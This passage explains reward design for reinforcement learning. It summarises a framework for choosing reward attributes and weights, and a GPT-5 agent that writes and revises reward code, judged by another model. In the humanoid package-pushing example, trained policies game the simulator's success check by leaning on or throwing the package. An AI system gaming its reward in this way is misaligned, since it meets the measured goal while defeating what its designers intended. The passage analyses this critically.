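Trial and error gives a designer no method for choosing attributes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes one that people without expertise could follow.

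In the first step, the designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" matter because they help "minimize time". The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds, or peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions.

This usually gives more attributes than anyone wants to measure, so the second step selects a set that is less work to measure. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each attribute to those it affects, gives each attribute a weight for the burden of measuring it, and marks the ones the reward must account for. An attribute is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A set covers every marked attribute exactly when it includes at least one attribute on every path from an attribute without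 causes to a marked one. The set with the lowest total weight is therefore a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time.

An attribute's causes can't always replace it in a weighted sum. Suppose the hospital wants its cart to be fast and not to frighten patients, and fright is speed times closeness. Speed and closeness cost 1 each to measure, and fright costs 3. The method selects speed and closeness, which cover fright for a total of 2, instead of speed and fright for 4. But in the earlier example with the corridor and the row of patients, no fixed weights on speed and closeness made only the acceptable trace optimal, while speed minus twice their product did. Here the graph step discards fright, which the reward needs.

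The third step finds the weights by asking the designer to compare invented traces. Suppose the reward is w for each minute saved and 1 − w for each dollar saved. The designer first chooses between saving one minute and saving one dollar. If they choose the minute, w is above ½, and they next choose between one minute and three dollars, which tests whether w is above ¾. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers determine w to within about 0.001. With n attributes, each answer removes part of an n-dimensional region of possible weights, and the method uses questions that cut near the region's centre. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept.

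Shi and Knox emphasize that the answers can never conflict, because each question only divides the weights that are still possible. But this also means that if the designer answers the first question wrongly, all later questions refine the wrong half, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the error. Invented traces may also be impossible in the actual environment, and a small error in the weights can still change the optimal policy.

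The paper proves that the graph step is correct and cites known bounds for the number of questions, but it reports no experiment or user study. So there is no evidence yet about whether non-experts can carry out the steps or whether the resulting rewards lead to acceptable behaviour.

### Rewards written by a language model

The trial-and-error loop can also run without a person. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write rewards as code for simulated robots. The model splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one. The model then uses recordings of the policies to score every subtask, describes what went wrong and revises the best candidate. After five rounds, the system returns the best reward it has found. On the harder tasks, it trains 40 policies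 to produce a single reward.

Lee and colleagues report two scores. The success rate comes from the simulator, which checks whether the robot achieved the goal, for instance whether the package is at its destination. The alignment rate is meant to show whether the robot also followed the instruction. To calculate it, Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each policy, four times per video, on a five-point scale. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

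They compared the system with rewards that people had written for the benchmarks and with Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model revises rewards from statistics alone.

| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly higher | 0.47 |
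| written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

On the 12 tabletop tasks, some of the rewards people wrote were even simpler, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An optimal policy for such a reward succeeds as often as possible, but the trained policies succeeded only 17% of the time because the agents rarely received any reward to learn from.

In one of the four humanoid tasks, the success rate revealed little about whether the traces were acceptable. The robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Early in the search, the policy succeeded every time, but its alignment rate was only 0.30 because the robot leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. Policies trained on Eureka's reward threw the package. Both behaviors fully met the simulator's success criterion but violated the instruction. The system detected the leaning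 and changed the code so that the robot received no reward for moving the package unless both hands were touching it. The alignment rate eventually rose to 0.68.

The alignment rate is closer to what a designer of acceptable traces wants to know, but it is an average, so a score of 0.68 could mean that every run was slightly off or that two-thirds were flawless and the rest terrible. It also depends on a model's visual accuracy, and Lee and colleagues list imperfect fine-grained visual reasoning among the limitations of the model that revises the rewards. The sample is also only five videos per policy. Even if all five were acceptable and the judge made no mistakes, this would rule out only violation probabilities above 45% for that policy, at 95% confidence.
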